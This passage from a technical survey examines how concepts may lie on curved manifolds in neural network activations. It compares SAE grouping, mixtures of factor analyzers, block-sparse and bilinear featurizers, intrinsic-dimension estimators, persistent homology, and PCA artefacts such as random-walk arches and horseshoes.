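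3. Group the features with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for communities with unusually strong internal links. The strength of a link is the absolute value of J, so mutual exclusion counts as much as joint firing.
4. Apply PCA to the strengths of the features in each group. Keep the group if the variance drops sharply after the first few components, as it should for a low-dimensional shape.

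They compared five measures of similarity on nine SAE features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation between feature strengths did not. But the probability that one feature is active given that another is worked about as well as the Ising model, so this test doesn't show that the more complicated model is necessary. The test may also underrate cosine similarity. With features for only Monday, Wednesday and Friday, every pair on the weekday circle has a negative cosine, whereas all seven features would form a ring.

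Bhalla and colleagues then applied the procedure to one of their Llama 3.1 8B SAEs. Temperature, colour and political bias appeared as separate groups. A manifold they had not been looking for also appeared as its own group. It represents uncertainty in scientific text and ranges over degrees of measurement error and imprecision. They present this finding as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses.

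They describe such grouping after training as a workaround. It works best when the couplings in a group are all positive or all negative, but they find that real SAEs mostly dilute manifolds, which mixes the signs. Rare features are also difficult to group. If two features each fire on one token in 10,000, they would coincide by chance only about once in 100 million tokens, so showing that they avoid each other takes an enormous amount of text. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report trying several ways of grouping features from vision models, including an Ising-style analysis, "without great success".

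### Local regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do without an SAE. They divide activation space into regions and learn a few directions of variation separately for each one, using a statistical model from the 1990s called a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). An activation in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖ z + ε.

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, and the columns of Wₖ are its local directions. The coordinates z follow a standard normal distribution, and ε is independent noise with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. Each region is thus a flattened Gaussian cloud. Training adjusts the regions and their weights πₖ to maximise the likelihood of the activations,

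Σ log( Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ) ),

where the outer sum runs over activations and N is the Gaussian density. To decompose a new activation, the method computes the probability that each region produced it. Usually one region dominates, and the activation is then approximately that region's centre plus a local offset. The unit of analysis is the region with its whole local subspace, because rotating the columns of Wₖ doesn't change the model.

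Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on activations from two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 100 million activations per mixture. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others covered a broad theme, such as film genres.

A curved concept can be split across several regions, each covering part of it with a flat patch, and this often gives a higher likelihood than using one region. On the weekday circle, seven small regions fit better than one region for the whole plane if the scatter around each day has a standard deviation below about 0.29. In their mixtures with 8,000 regions, Shafran and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and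 all three did in 20%. One group of neighbouring regions covered different emotions. Some regions therefore still have to be grouped after the mixture is fitted, and those with neighbouring centres are an obvious place to start.

Shafran and colleagues compared the mixtures with public SAEs by measuring how much of each decomposition people could interpret, weighting every part by its length. The average was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs. These scores are hard to compare because the criteria differed. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if its existing description fitted the context, while a local offset counted if it placed the activation among similar examples. A typical activation also has only two parts to judge in a mixture, compared with dozens in an SAE.

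The mixtures also did better than SAEs on RAVEL, a test of whether changing selected components changes one fact about an entity. When that fact was the continent, they scored 85.7% on Gemma, compared with 71.7% for SAEs. But the centres alone scored 86%, so this result is evidence that the regions' positions are useful, not their local shape. On a multiple-choice test, however, removing the local directions lowered the score from 80% to 39%. Both tests use labelled examples to choose the components, so they don't measure whether the method can find the relevant components without labels.

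The mixture's main weakness is that it describes an activation by one region, whereas the additive model describes it as a sum of several concepts. A region for a cold Tuesday in March has to represent the combination of temperature, day and month. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for dictionaries made of points. If the points cover all sums of two manifolds, the points generally don't lie near either manifold alone. The MFA they trained on Llama 3.1 8B explained only about 55% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for their SAEs of the usual types.

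### Blocks of directions

The block-sparse featurizer of Fel and colleagues keeps the additive model and changes the unit from a direction to a block of b directions. Each block g has a matrix D_g that spans a small subspace and a list of coordinates z_g that locates the activation within it. The aim is to minimise

½ ‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks).

The objective favours decompositions with few concepts present, but it doesn't require sparsity in the coordinates that locate the activation on each concept's manifold. Fel and colleagues derive it from a probabilistic model in which each block is off with probability 1 − π. When a block is on, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of a given radius. If the activation also contains Gaussian noise, its most probable decomposition is the one that minimises the objective.

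Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so they train three approximations. The simplest one works like this:

1. A linear encoder computes the coordinates of all blocks.
2. For each block, it computes the norm ‖z_g‖, which measures how strongly the block is present.
3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.
4. A linear decoder adds up the contributions of the remaining blocks, and training minimises the reconstruction error.

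The second version uses the same matrix to encode and decode and makes the directions in each block orthogonal. The third shrinks every block's norm by a fixed amount, which removes weak blocks without choosing in advance how many to remove.

None of the versions applies a ReLU to individual coordinates, so the coordinates can be negative. This lets one block with coordinates cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7) represent every day on the weekday circle, whereas an ordinary SAE, whose features can't be negative, needs at least three features to cover the circle. Only a block's norm determines whether it is active, so the axes within the block have no special meaning.

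In DINOv3, the vision model from the previous section, the blocks include manifolds for lighting and shadows. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) also describes a block for arches in which position runs from the foot of the arch to the top. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving through a block for pretzels produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

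They measured the effective number of dimensions in each of about 32,000 blocks. Most blocks used two to four dimensions, and they rarely used more than four even when 16 were available. They conclude that most visual concepts are multidimensional, though they don't regard this as a final answer and expect that other domains may need other methods.

That conclusion depends on each block holding only one concept. In tests on artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-dimensional blocks that contained as many as three unrelated straight features, and such a block would also appear multidimensional. They tried to prevent this by giving the model blocks of one, two and three dimensions. In the simplest version, the large blocks had larger norms and crowded out the small ones, and none of their three corrections worked.

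### Quadratic features

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, keep one number for each feature but make it a quadratic function of the activation, zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx. With Wᵢ = uuᵀ + vvᵀ, for example, the feature's value is

(u · x)² + (v · x)².

If we ignore the part that all weekdays share, one quadratic feature can detect the whole circle, because it equals 1 for every day on the circle and 0 for an activation with no component in the circle's plane.

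A bilinear autoencoder learns such features by reconstructing the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the products of all pairs of entries of x. It minimises the error

‖xxᵀ − Σ zᵢWᵢ‖²

together with a penalty that favours features active on few inputs. The matrix is very large, but the error can be calculated without building it. Dooms and colleagues compare three versions. In the atomic version, every Wᵢ is a single direction multiplied by itself, wwᵀ. In the composite version, it is a weighted sum of a few such terms from a shared dictionary. In the unrestricted quadratic version, it can combine any number of them. The composite version is the one intended for finding manifolds, and its unit is the small subspace that Wᵢ picks out.

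The circle feature has the same value for all seven days, so a researcher has to project the original activation onto the plane to see which day it represents. The feature also doesn't reconstruct the day, because for a point p on the circle, the best multiple of uuᵀ + vvᵀ accounts for only half of the squared size of ppᵀ. Two more quadratic features in the same plane would supply the rest, so the training objective can still reward splitting one manifold among several features.

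Dooms and colleagues trained these models on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model. In every layer they tested, the composite version had a lower reconstruction error than the atomic one, and the unrestricted version had the lowest. At layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most composite features well. One of these features arranges uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows.

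The features have few dimensions partly because the composite version allows only 0.1% of the possible weights to be non-zero. Without this limit, the features used many dimensions. When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, individual features agreed by only 15 to 50% between models, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared SAEs. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing these features changes the model's output.

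### Tests with a known answer

Researchers again test methods on artificial sums of points from known shapes, because a method can have low reconstruction error without separating the right manifolds. They match each shape to the unit whose firing best predicts that the shape is present, then measure how much of the shape's variance that unit reconstructs.

In the test by Fel and colleagues, the three block-sparse versions reached an R² between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99, while an ordinary SAE reached about 0.53. The published form of MFA shattered or collapsed the shapes. This is unsurprising because the data followed the additive model that block sparsity assumes, while MFA assumes a mixture of regions.

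An independent test by Jerpelea and Ananthram gave lower scores. They placed 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in a 128-dimensional space and added four of them for each data point. They compared one block-sparse version with an SAE of the same size, using the SAE's features both individually and grouped by two methods based on firing statistics. In half of the experiments, certain shapes tended to occur together.

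| Method | R², independent shapes | R², correlated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, individual features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping sparse autoencoder (SAE) features recovers much of the structure that the SAE splits among them, but correlations between concepts can cause separate manifolds to be merged. Grouping by partial correlation is less likely to merge them because, like the Ising model, it accounts for the other features when measuring how two features are related.

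Some shapes were also split, usually between two blocks with nearly orthogonal subspaces. Changing the total number of blocks didn't help, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four caused every shape to be split. The conditions were otherwise ideal, since the size and number of active blocks matched the data, which a researcher can't arrange for a real model. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on two real vision models, most concepts were again spread over several blocks.

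They reduced the splitting with a new selection rule called Tournament Top-K. It goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with that of a block already selected. If the overlap between two blocks later becomes large enough, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. On the correlated data, the share of shapes that the method recovered well rose from 0.77 to 0.90.

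In real models, the correct shape is unknown, so Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MaxBench*, test representations by steering models with them. For a concept such as animals, they sample points from the shape a method has found, move the model's activations toward each point, and examine the text the model produces. A representation is exclusive if the text is always about animals, and complete if the samples cover many different animals. *MaxBench* compares ten methods on six concepts and four language models.

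Steering with subspaces offset from the origin was more reliable than steering with single directions or subspaces through the origin, mostly because of the offset. Curves fitted through class means were competitive with the best methods, but they work only for concepts with ordered values, such as days and years. No method consistently did better than prompting the model.

In this comparison, only SAEs and MFA learned from general text, and both still needed labelled examples to select the features or region for each concept. MaxBench therefore measures how well a method represents a known concept, not whether it can discover an unknown one. It also puts both methods at some disadvantage. It gives the SAE subspaces no offset, although the offset provides much of the benefit, and it uses a single region for MFA, although Shafran and colleagues find that concepts often extend over several.

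### Why did the first searches find so few?

Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,500 clusters in two models and found five clear circles, representing only three concepts. They offered four possible explanations: they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most manifolds may need more than two dimensions, their clustering method may have been too weak, or there may not be many manifolds to find.

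Later groups mostly blame the method. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the problem to dilution, which clustering by cosine similarity can't undo. Fel and colleagues attribute it to the SAE's assumption that each concept is a direction. Shafran and colleagues agree, and add that nothing in an SAE links the directions that belong to one concept. Dooms and colleagues think many concepts look approximately linear but have further structure around them, which one-dimensional features discard.

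There is good evidence that SAEs hide some manifolds, because known ones such as the temperature scale appear in pieces. The number of unknown curves is much less certain. Engels and colleagues counted only shapes that were obvious in a two-dimensional plot and couldn't be split into simpler features. The newer estimates count any unit that uses more than one dimension, which includes clouds, clusters and blocks that have merged unrelated directions. The largest estimate also comes from a vision model, and images of a three-dimensional world may well contain more continuous variation than text.

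## What can dimension estimates and topology show?

A researcher can also describe a cloud of activations without splitting it into concepts. Intrinsic dimension estimators measure how many coordinates are needed to locate a point in the cloud. Persistent homology, a method from topology, counts the cloud's separate pieces, loops and cavities. Both methods use only the distances between points, so they don't need labels or an SAE.

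### Counting dimensions from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, now one of the most common dimension estimators for neural networks. It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to rᵈ. If the density of points is roughly constant around a given point, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the share of the volume that the smaller ball takes up, which is μ⁻ᵈ. So the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ, whatever the density. If F(μ) is the share of points whose ratio is at most μ, then

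d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ.

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Find r₁ and r₂ for each of the N points and compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
2. Sort the ratios and set F to i/N for the ith smallest.
3. Discard the largest 10%, because a few extreme ratios can distort the fit.
4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut. Half of the ratios lie below the median, so d is approximately log 2 / log(median ratio). Here are seven irregularly spaced points on a line:

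| Position | r₁ | r₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The median ratio is 2, so the estimate is exactly 1. The median would be about 1.41 in a plane, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. High dimensions are hard to tell apart because their ratios are all close to 1.

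The points also have to be roughly a random sample. On the weekday circle, each day's two nearest neighbours are at the same distance, so every ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the estimate is infinite. TwoNN is therefore unsuitable for evenly spaced class means, even when they clearly form a curve.

### Noise, sample size and curvature

Curvature has little effect on the dimension estimate if the sample is dense, because a curved surface is nearly flat over the distance from a point to its two nearest neighbours. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, which is a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

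Noise is a bigger problem, and more data can make it worse. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 of the points, the estimate was 2. With more, the neighbours were so close together that their distances reflected the noise, and the estimate rose. With very few points, it fell toward 1, since any two points lie on a line. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range of sample sizes over which it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces Gride, which compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the second and the fourth. This makes it more robust to noise and shows how the dimension changes with scale.

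Sharp boundaries raise the dimension estimate, and a high true dimension lowers it because the number of points needed grows very quickly with dimension. TwoNN is accurate up to about 20 dimensions, and above that researchers usually treat its estimate as a lower bound. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) also points out that stretching one coordinate by a large factor reduces the measured dimension to one, even though the other coordinates still exist.

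### Profiles across layers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional image classifiers. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers, to between 100 and 120 in two of the three families of networks, and then fell. In the last hidden layer it was between 12 and 25, and networks with lower values classified new images more accurately (the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94). In networks with random weights, the estimate was flat across layers.

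Ansuini and colleagues also compared TwoNN with PCA. In the last hidden layer of the network VGG-16, TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions, whereas PCA needed about 200 components to capture 90% of the variance. The TwoNN estimate for a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance was two orders of magnitude higher than for the real data. They concluded that the activations lie on curved manifolds.

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to transformers, averaging the activations over each input sequence. In protein models, the estimated dimension peaked at 20 to 32, depending on model size, settled between 5 and 7 in the middle layers and rose again at the end. In image models, it peaked at 25 to 32 and fell to about 22, and the larger models had a second, lower peak. The layers just after the first peak were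 the most useful for recognising related proteins or classifying images, so researchers could use these estimates to choose a layer without labels.

These measurements remain valid, but later work has undermined their interpretation. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and so can't increase dimension. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite number of token sequences produces only separate points.

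When Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the Gride estimates of intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers of all three models. The distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios toward 1 and raises the estimate. If neighbours at distances 1 and 2 move to 11 and 12, for example, the estimate from the median formula jumps from 1 to 8. The estimates also closely followed the entropy of the PCA spectrum, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the layer-by-layer estimates actually reflect this spread.

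Their theorem rules out a literal reading of the profiles but allows a weaker one. Suppose a sheet is a thousand times longer than it is wide, and a layer widens it until it is square. The sheet's true dimension stays at two, but at a practical sample size the estimate may rise from one to two. Facco and colleagues had argued that a useful estimate should count only the directions in which the data vary appreciably. On that view, the early layers do make more directions large enough to count, though they can't create new ones.

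### Growing balls around points

Dimension can't distinguish a ring from an open arc, since both are one-dimensional, but persistent homology can. It places a ball of radius r around every data point, then increases r. As the balls grow, they overlap and merge into larger pieces, and a chain of them may close into a loop around a hole, which the balls eventually cover. The method records the radius at which each loop appears and the radius at which it fills in. A loop that survives over a wide range of radii probably reflects the shape of the data.

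For small sets of points at distance 1 from the centre, we can work out these radii by hand:

| Points | Loop appears | Loop fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weekdays around the circle | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| The same circle without Sunday | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Seven evenly spaced points on a half circle | never | – |
| Seven unit vectors at right angles to one another | 0.71 | 0.82 |

On the full circle, the loop appears when neighbouring balls touch and lasts until the balls reach the centre. On the half circle, the balls at the two ends first meet at the centre, just as all the others reach it, so no hole forms. Without Sunday, the circle's loop appears later and lasts less than half as long. Seven unrelated directions give 15 loops, but all fill in almost at once.

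Ripples don't affect the result as long as distant stretches of the curve don't come close to each other, but stray points do. A single point at the centre of the weekday circle would make the loop fill in at 0.55 instead of 1.00. Similarly, in the weekday cone from the first section, any activations that represent the day only weakly fill the middle of the circle, and the loop disappears unless the researcher first rescales the activations to equal length.

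### Rings and tori in the brain

Neuroscientists have used persistent homology to settle questions about shape that PCA plots left open. Each head-direction cell fires when an animal faces a particular way, and theories of the circuit predicted that the cells' joint activity should form a ring. In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri and co-workers tested this on recordings from mice. Their method, as described in *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), identifies the ring with persistent homology and then fits a spline along it. The position on the spline estimates the unknown variable without using the animal's behaviour. While the mice were awake, this position matched their head direction.

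Sleep provided the main control. The ring was also present in REM sleep, when the head doesn't move, so it could not simply be a copy of changing sensory input. The review *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022) shows that in non-REM sleep the activity of the same cells no longer followed the one-dimensional ring, so the method doesn't find a clean ring in every recording from these cells.

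Grid cells fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. A leading theory predicted that the joint activity of grid cells with the same spacing should lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, whatever the shape of the room. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. In 2022, Richard Gardner and co-workers found these features in recordings of many hundreds of grid cells in rats. The loops and cavity lasted longer than those in shuffled versions of the recordings. Individual cells also kept their positions on the torus in different environments and during sleep, which counts against theories that derive the pattern from sensory input alone.

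### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings form a manifold. Token embeddings are the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary before the first layer. Around each token, the researchers counted how many others lie within a radius r. On a manifold of dimension d, this number grows as rᵈ, so a plot of its logarithm against log r should be a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly, they reject the manifold hypothesis at that token.

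They also tested the looser fibre bundle hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall but not rise as the radius grows. A rope, for instance, is three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from a distance.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

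The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand. Its significance level is also 0.001, so chance alone would produce about that many rejections without a correction for multiple testing. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values include this correction, and the smallest p-value in every model is below one in a million, so at least some of the irregularities are probably real. Several tokens that violate the looser hypothesis, such as "monitor" and "affect", have more than one meaning or grammatical role.

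Robinson and colleagues argue more broadly that the local dimension varies too much from token to token for the tokens to lie on a single manifold. In Mistral 7B, half of the small-scale estimates lie between 9 and 220. Some of this variation must be estimation error. In Llemma 7B, the quartiles are all 4,096, the full width of the space, and 32,016 points are hardly enough to establish such a high dimension. Strong curvature, rather than a corner or a junction, may also cause a rejection, because the test assumes a limit on curvature that they set by inspecting a sample of plots. They predict that models will respond less stably to prompts containing irregular tokens, but they did not measure this.

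One reply is that the space may be a stratified space, made of manifolds of different dimensions joined together, like a sheet of paper with a thread attached. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), from Robinson's own group, describes one model's token space this way, with no piece above 14 dimensions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts the objection to a single manifold and assumes only that small neighbourhoods are close to one or a few smooth pieces, which is enough to estimate dimension and direction locally.

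The additive model from the first section also implies that activations inside the network lie on pieces of different dimensions. An activation lies on a one-dimensional piece when one curve is active and generally on a two-dimensional piece when two are active. The pieces meet where a concept switches off. This space can contain a weekday circle even though the space as a whole is not a manifold.

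In *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025), Li and Sarwate looked for such pieces in the last layer of several language models, using 500 texts from each of six sources. In Llama 3.2 1B, they found five pieces that needed between 2 and 16 principal components to capture 75% of their variance. This is weak evidence for a stratified space, because they fixed the number of pieces in advance, and PCA would probably give unequal dimensions for the parts of almost any uneven cloud of points. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) studied a transformer trained to play a game and found that the local dimension generally rose sharply just before the agent reached a goal. It conjectures that several pieces meet where the dimension rises.

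### Tangent spaces and linear methods

A manifold's tangent space at a smooth point is the flat space that touches it there. Mackey and colleagues used tangent spaces to separate the straight and curved parts of an activation, as the first section described. They tested the method on a small network where the correct separation was known. The network had to do two tasks with a 16-dimensional residual stream. It used two circles for addition modulo 53, and it represented a list of eight numbers, which it had to reconstruct, along directions. When the researchers kept only the tangent part of each activation, the network could still reconstruct the list, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition and badly damaged the reconstruction.

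This worked well when the tangent space was estimated by tracing small changes in the input forward through the network. PCA on each activation's nearest neighbours worked less well, because some neighbours belonged to other pieces of the space. The separation was also unusually easy, since the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart and its circles were nearly perfect. In the language models, straight features dominated, and arithmetic was the clearest exception. Discarding the straight part improved the readout of intermediate results in OLMo-2 7B, while discarding either part made it worse in Llama-3.2 3B.

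Mackey and colleagues also prove a limit on linear methods based on derivatives. Their readout, the J-lens, averages how the model's final activations respond to small changes in an earlier layer, including changes that leave the manifold. Two networks can agree at every point on the manifold and still respond differently to such changes. Take a circle with a² + b² = 1, and add

c · a(a² + b² − 1)

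to any output of the network. The bracket is zero everywhere on the circle, so the output there stays the same, but the average derivative with respect to a increases by c. The readout can therefore change without any change in the model's behaviour on real inputs, and Mackey and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale in Llama.

Restricting the readout to tangent directions would avoid the problem, but it performed much worse. The restricted responses differed from point to point, so they partly cancelled when averaged, increasingly so in later layers.

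### Comparing shapes between networks

To test whether two networks represent the same inputs in the same way, researchers often use measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes analysis, which compare the positions of points in activation space. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) calls this extrinsic similarity. Intrinsic similarity compares only the distances and angles within each surface formed by the activations. A flat sheet and a Swiss roll differ extrinsically but are intrinsically the same, because rolling up the sheet doesn't change distances along it.

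Their method, metric similarity analysis, calculates how each network locally stretches the inputs. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input coordinates, the matrix G = JᵀJ gives the lengths and angles of small steps. For two networks with matrices G and G′, the method solves Gv = λG′v and computes the distance

1 − √(λ_min / λ_max),

averaged over the inputs. If one network stretches a sheet to twice its length in one direction and the other leaves it alone, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and the distance is 0.5. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino found that the method distinguished networks that had learned new features from networks that had barely changed their initial ones, while common measures rated the two kinds as very similar.

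However, this distance cannot distinguish one curve from another. A curve has only one coordinate and therefore only one eigenvalue, so the distance between any two curves is zero, whether they are straight, circular or rippled. Haiku's character-count curve differs from a straight line only in its extrinsic geometry, meaning how it bends within activation space.

### Many manifolds added together

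The intrinsic dimension of a whole cloud of activations doesn't show whether any single concept lies on a curve. When several manifolds are added, their dimensions generally add up, so ten straight features of varying strength give a ten-dimensional cloud, and so do five cones like the one for weekdays, each with an angle and an intensity. A high estimate doesn't rule out curves, because a hundred of them can add up to a hundred-dimensional cloud.

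Even the gap between TwoNN and PCA estimates that Ansuini and colleagues observed can arise without curves. Suppose a network has 200 straight features and each input activates 18 of them. Inputs that share the same 18 features lie on a flat 18-dimensional piece, while the whole cloud spans 200 dimensions. With enough data, TwoNN would give about 18 and PCA close to 200, although the cloud is curved only in the sense that its flat pieces meet at angles.

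Topological methods have a similar problem. Two independent circles added together form a torus, and ten form a ten-dimensional shape with ten independent loops. If each circle represented a concept with seven values, covering every combination once would take 282 million activations. In practice, the nearest neighbours of a sentence about Tuesday will mostly be sentences on the same subject, whatever day they mention, so the balls around the activations will merge along other dimensions long before they connect the days into a loop.

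The neuroscientists largely avoided this problem because they recorded from cells already known to represent one kind of variable. A language model has no separate region for weekdays, so researchers first have to isolate the concept, by averaging over everything else or by finding a subspace for it. The dimension and topology they measure depend on how well they isolate it.

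## How can a real curve be told from an artefact?

Once researchers have isolated a concept, they usually judge its shape from a PCA plot. PCA can produce an arch or a ring with all the values in order from many kinds of ordered data, including data with no particular shape, so such a plot doesn't by itself show that the curve is real.

### PCA of a random walk

The clearest case is a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction regardless of the steps before it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk in a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps. They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any ordered sequence of vectors. They used circulant matrices, but there is a shorter route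 to the same result. Let time run from 0 to 1 along the walk:

1. In so many dimensions, random steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another. Only the steps that two positions share contribute to their inner product, so the inner product at times s and t is proportional to the smaller of s and t.
2. PCA subtracts the average position. The coordinate along a component with variance λ is then a function f(t) that satisfies f″ = −f/λ, with f′ = 0 at both ends of the walk.
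3. The solutions are fₖ(t) = cos(πkt) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with λₖ = 1/(π²k²).
4. These variances add up to 1/6, so the kth component holds a share of 6/(π²k²).

The first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. The first two together account for 76%, which the paper reports as roughly 80%, and the first 12 account for 95%.

The first two coordinates follow cos(πt) and cos(2πt). Plotted against each other, they form a U-shaped parabola, because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots closely matched the predicted curves. Another random walk would give the same U, but in a different plane.

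PCA only rotates and projects the data, so a straight line would stay straight. The walk looks bent because it keeps turning into new dimensions, so after n steps of length 1 it has moved only about √n from its starting point. The U is a correct projection of that path, but it doesn't distinguish this path from others.

If a random walk has to return to its starting point, its components come in pairs of equal size, and the first pair traces a circle. This matters for weekdays. The seven class means could have any of these arrangements:

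| Arrangement of the seven means | Plot of the first two components | Share of variance in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | Regular heptagon, days in order | 100% |
| Closed random walk | Regular heptagon, days in order | 66% |
| Seven unrelated directions | No fixed order | 33% |

A well-ordered ring is therefore weak evidence of a flat circle unless its plane holds most of the variance between the means.

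The formula also gives a baseline for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Six components would hold 91% of the variance of a long random walk, which makes the 95% that Gurnee and colleagues found for Haiku's class means less striking. The ringing is better evidence of a real curve, because the expected distance between two points on a random walk keeps growing with the number of steps between them. A strong second peak in similarity therefore requires a structure more regular than a random walk.

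Activations tracked across layers are especially likely to resemble a random walk, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream. *The purposeful drunkard* warns that random-walk behaviour in such a plot is not evidence of a pattern in how the layers process the data.

### Smoothness, shifts and horseshoes

In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA can also find waves in neuroscience recordings that contain no oscillation. One cause is smoothness, meaning that measurements close together in time or space resemble each other. Another is small shifts. Suppose every recording contains a single bump g(t), which arrives a little later or earlier each time. For a small delay τ,

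g(t − τ) ≈ g(t) − τ g′(t) + ½ τ² g″(t).

Most of the variation between recordings then follows g′, which swings up and down once, and g″ adds a faster wave. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, found the same connection in physics. If a system's statistics are the same at every position, its principal components correspond to Fourier waves.

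*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, illustrates the problem with three data sets that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Dyer and Kording conclude that any result of dimensionality reduction is compatible with many possible realities. More flexible methods don't necessarily help. Dyer and Kording mention that jPCA, which is designed to look for rotations, has found them in data that had none.

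Statisticians have long known the arch as the "horseshoe". In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) measured how often each pair of 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed in their 2005 votes. They converted this into a dissimilarity that levels off for members who are far apart. The resulting map had two horseshoes, one for each party. In their model, the members of a party lie on a straight line. Exact distances would recover the line, but a measure that is reliable only for close neighbours turns it into a horseshoe. The order along the horseshoes was still real, since it mostly agreed with independent ratings of how liberal each member was.

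A plot can even suggest a cycle when the values form a sequence with two ends. For example, twelve values in a row might have a cosine similarity of 0.5 between neighbours and 0 between all other pairs, including the first and last. Plotted on the first two principal components, they form a ring that looks almost closed, because the gap between the first and last values is only 30% wider than the widest gap between neighbours. In the full space, the first and last values are as far apart as any other pair that aren't neighbours. The only hint that the plot is misleading is that the two components account for just 36% of the variance.

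### What the picture does establish

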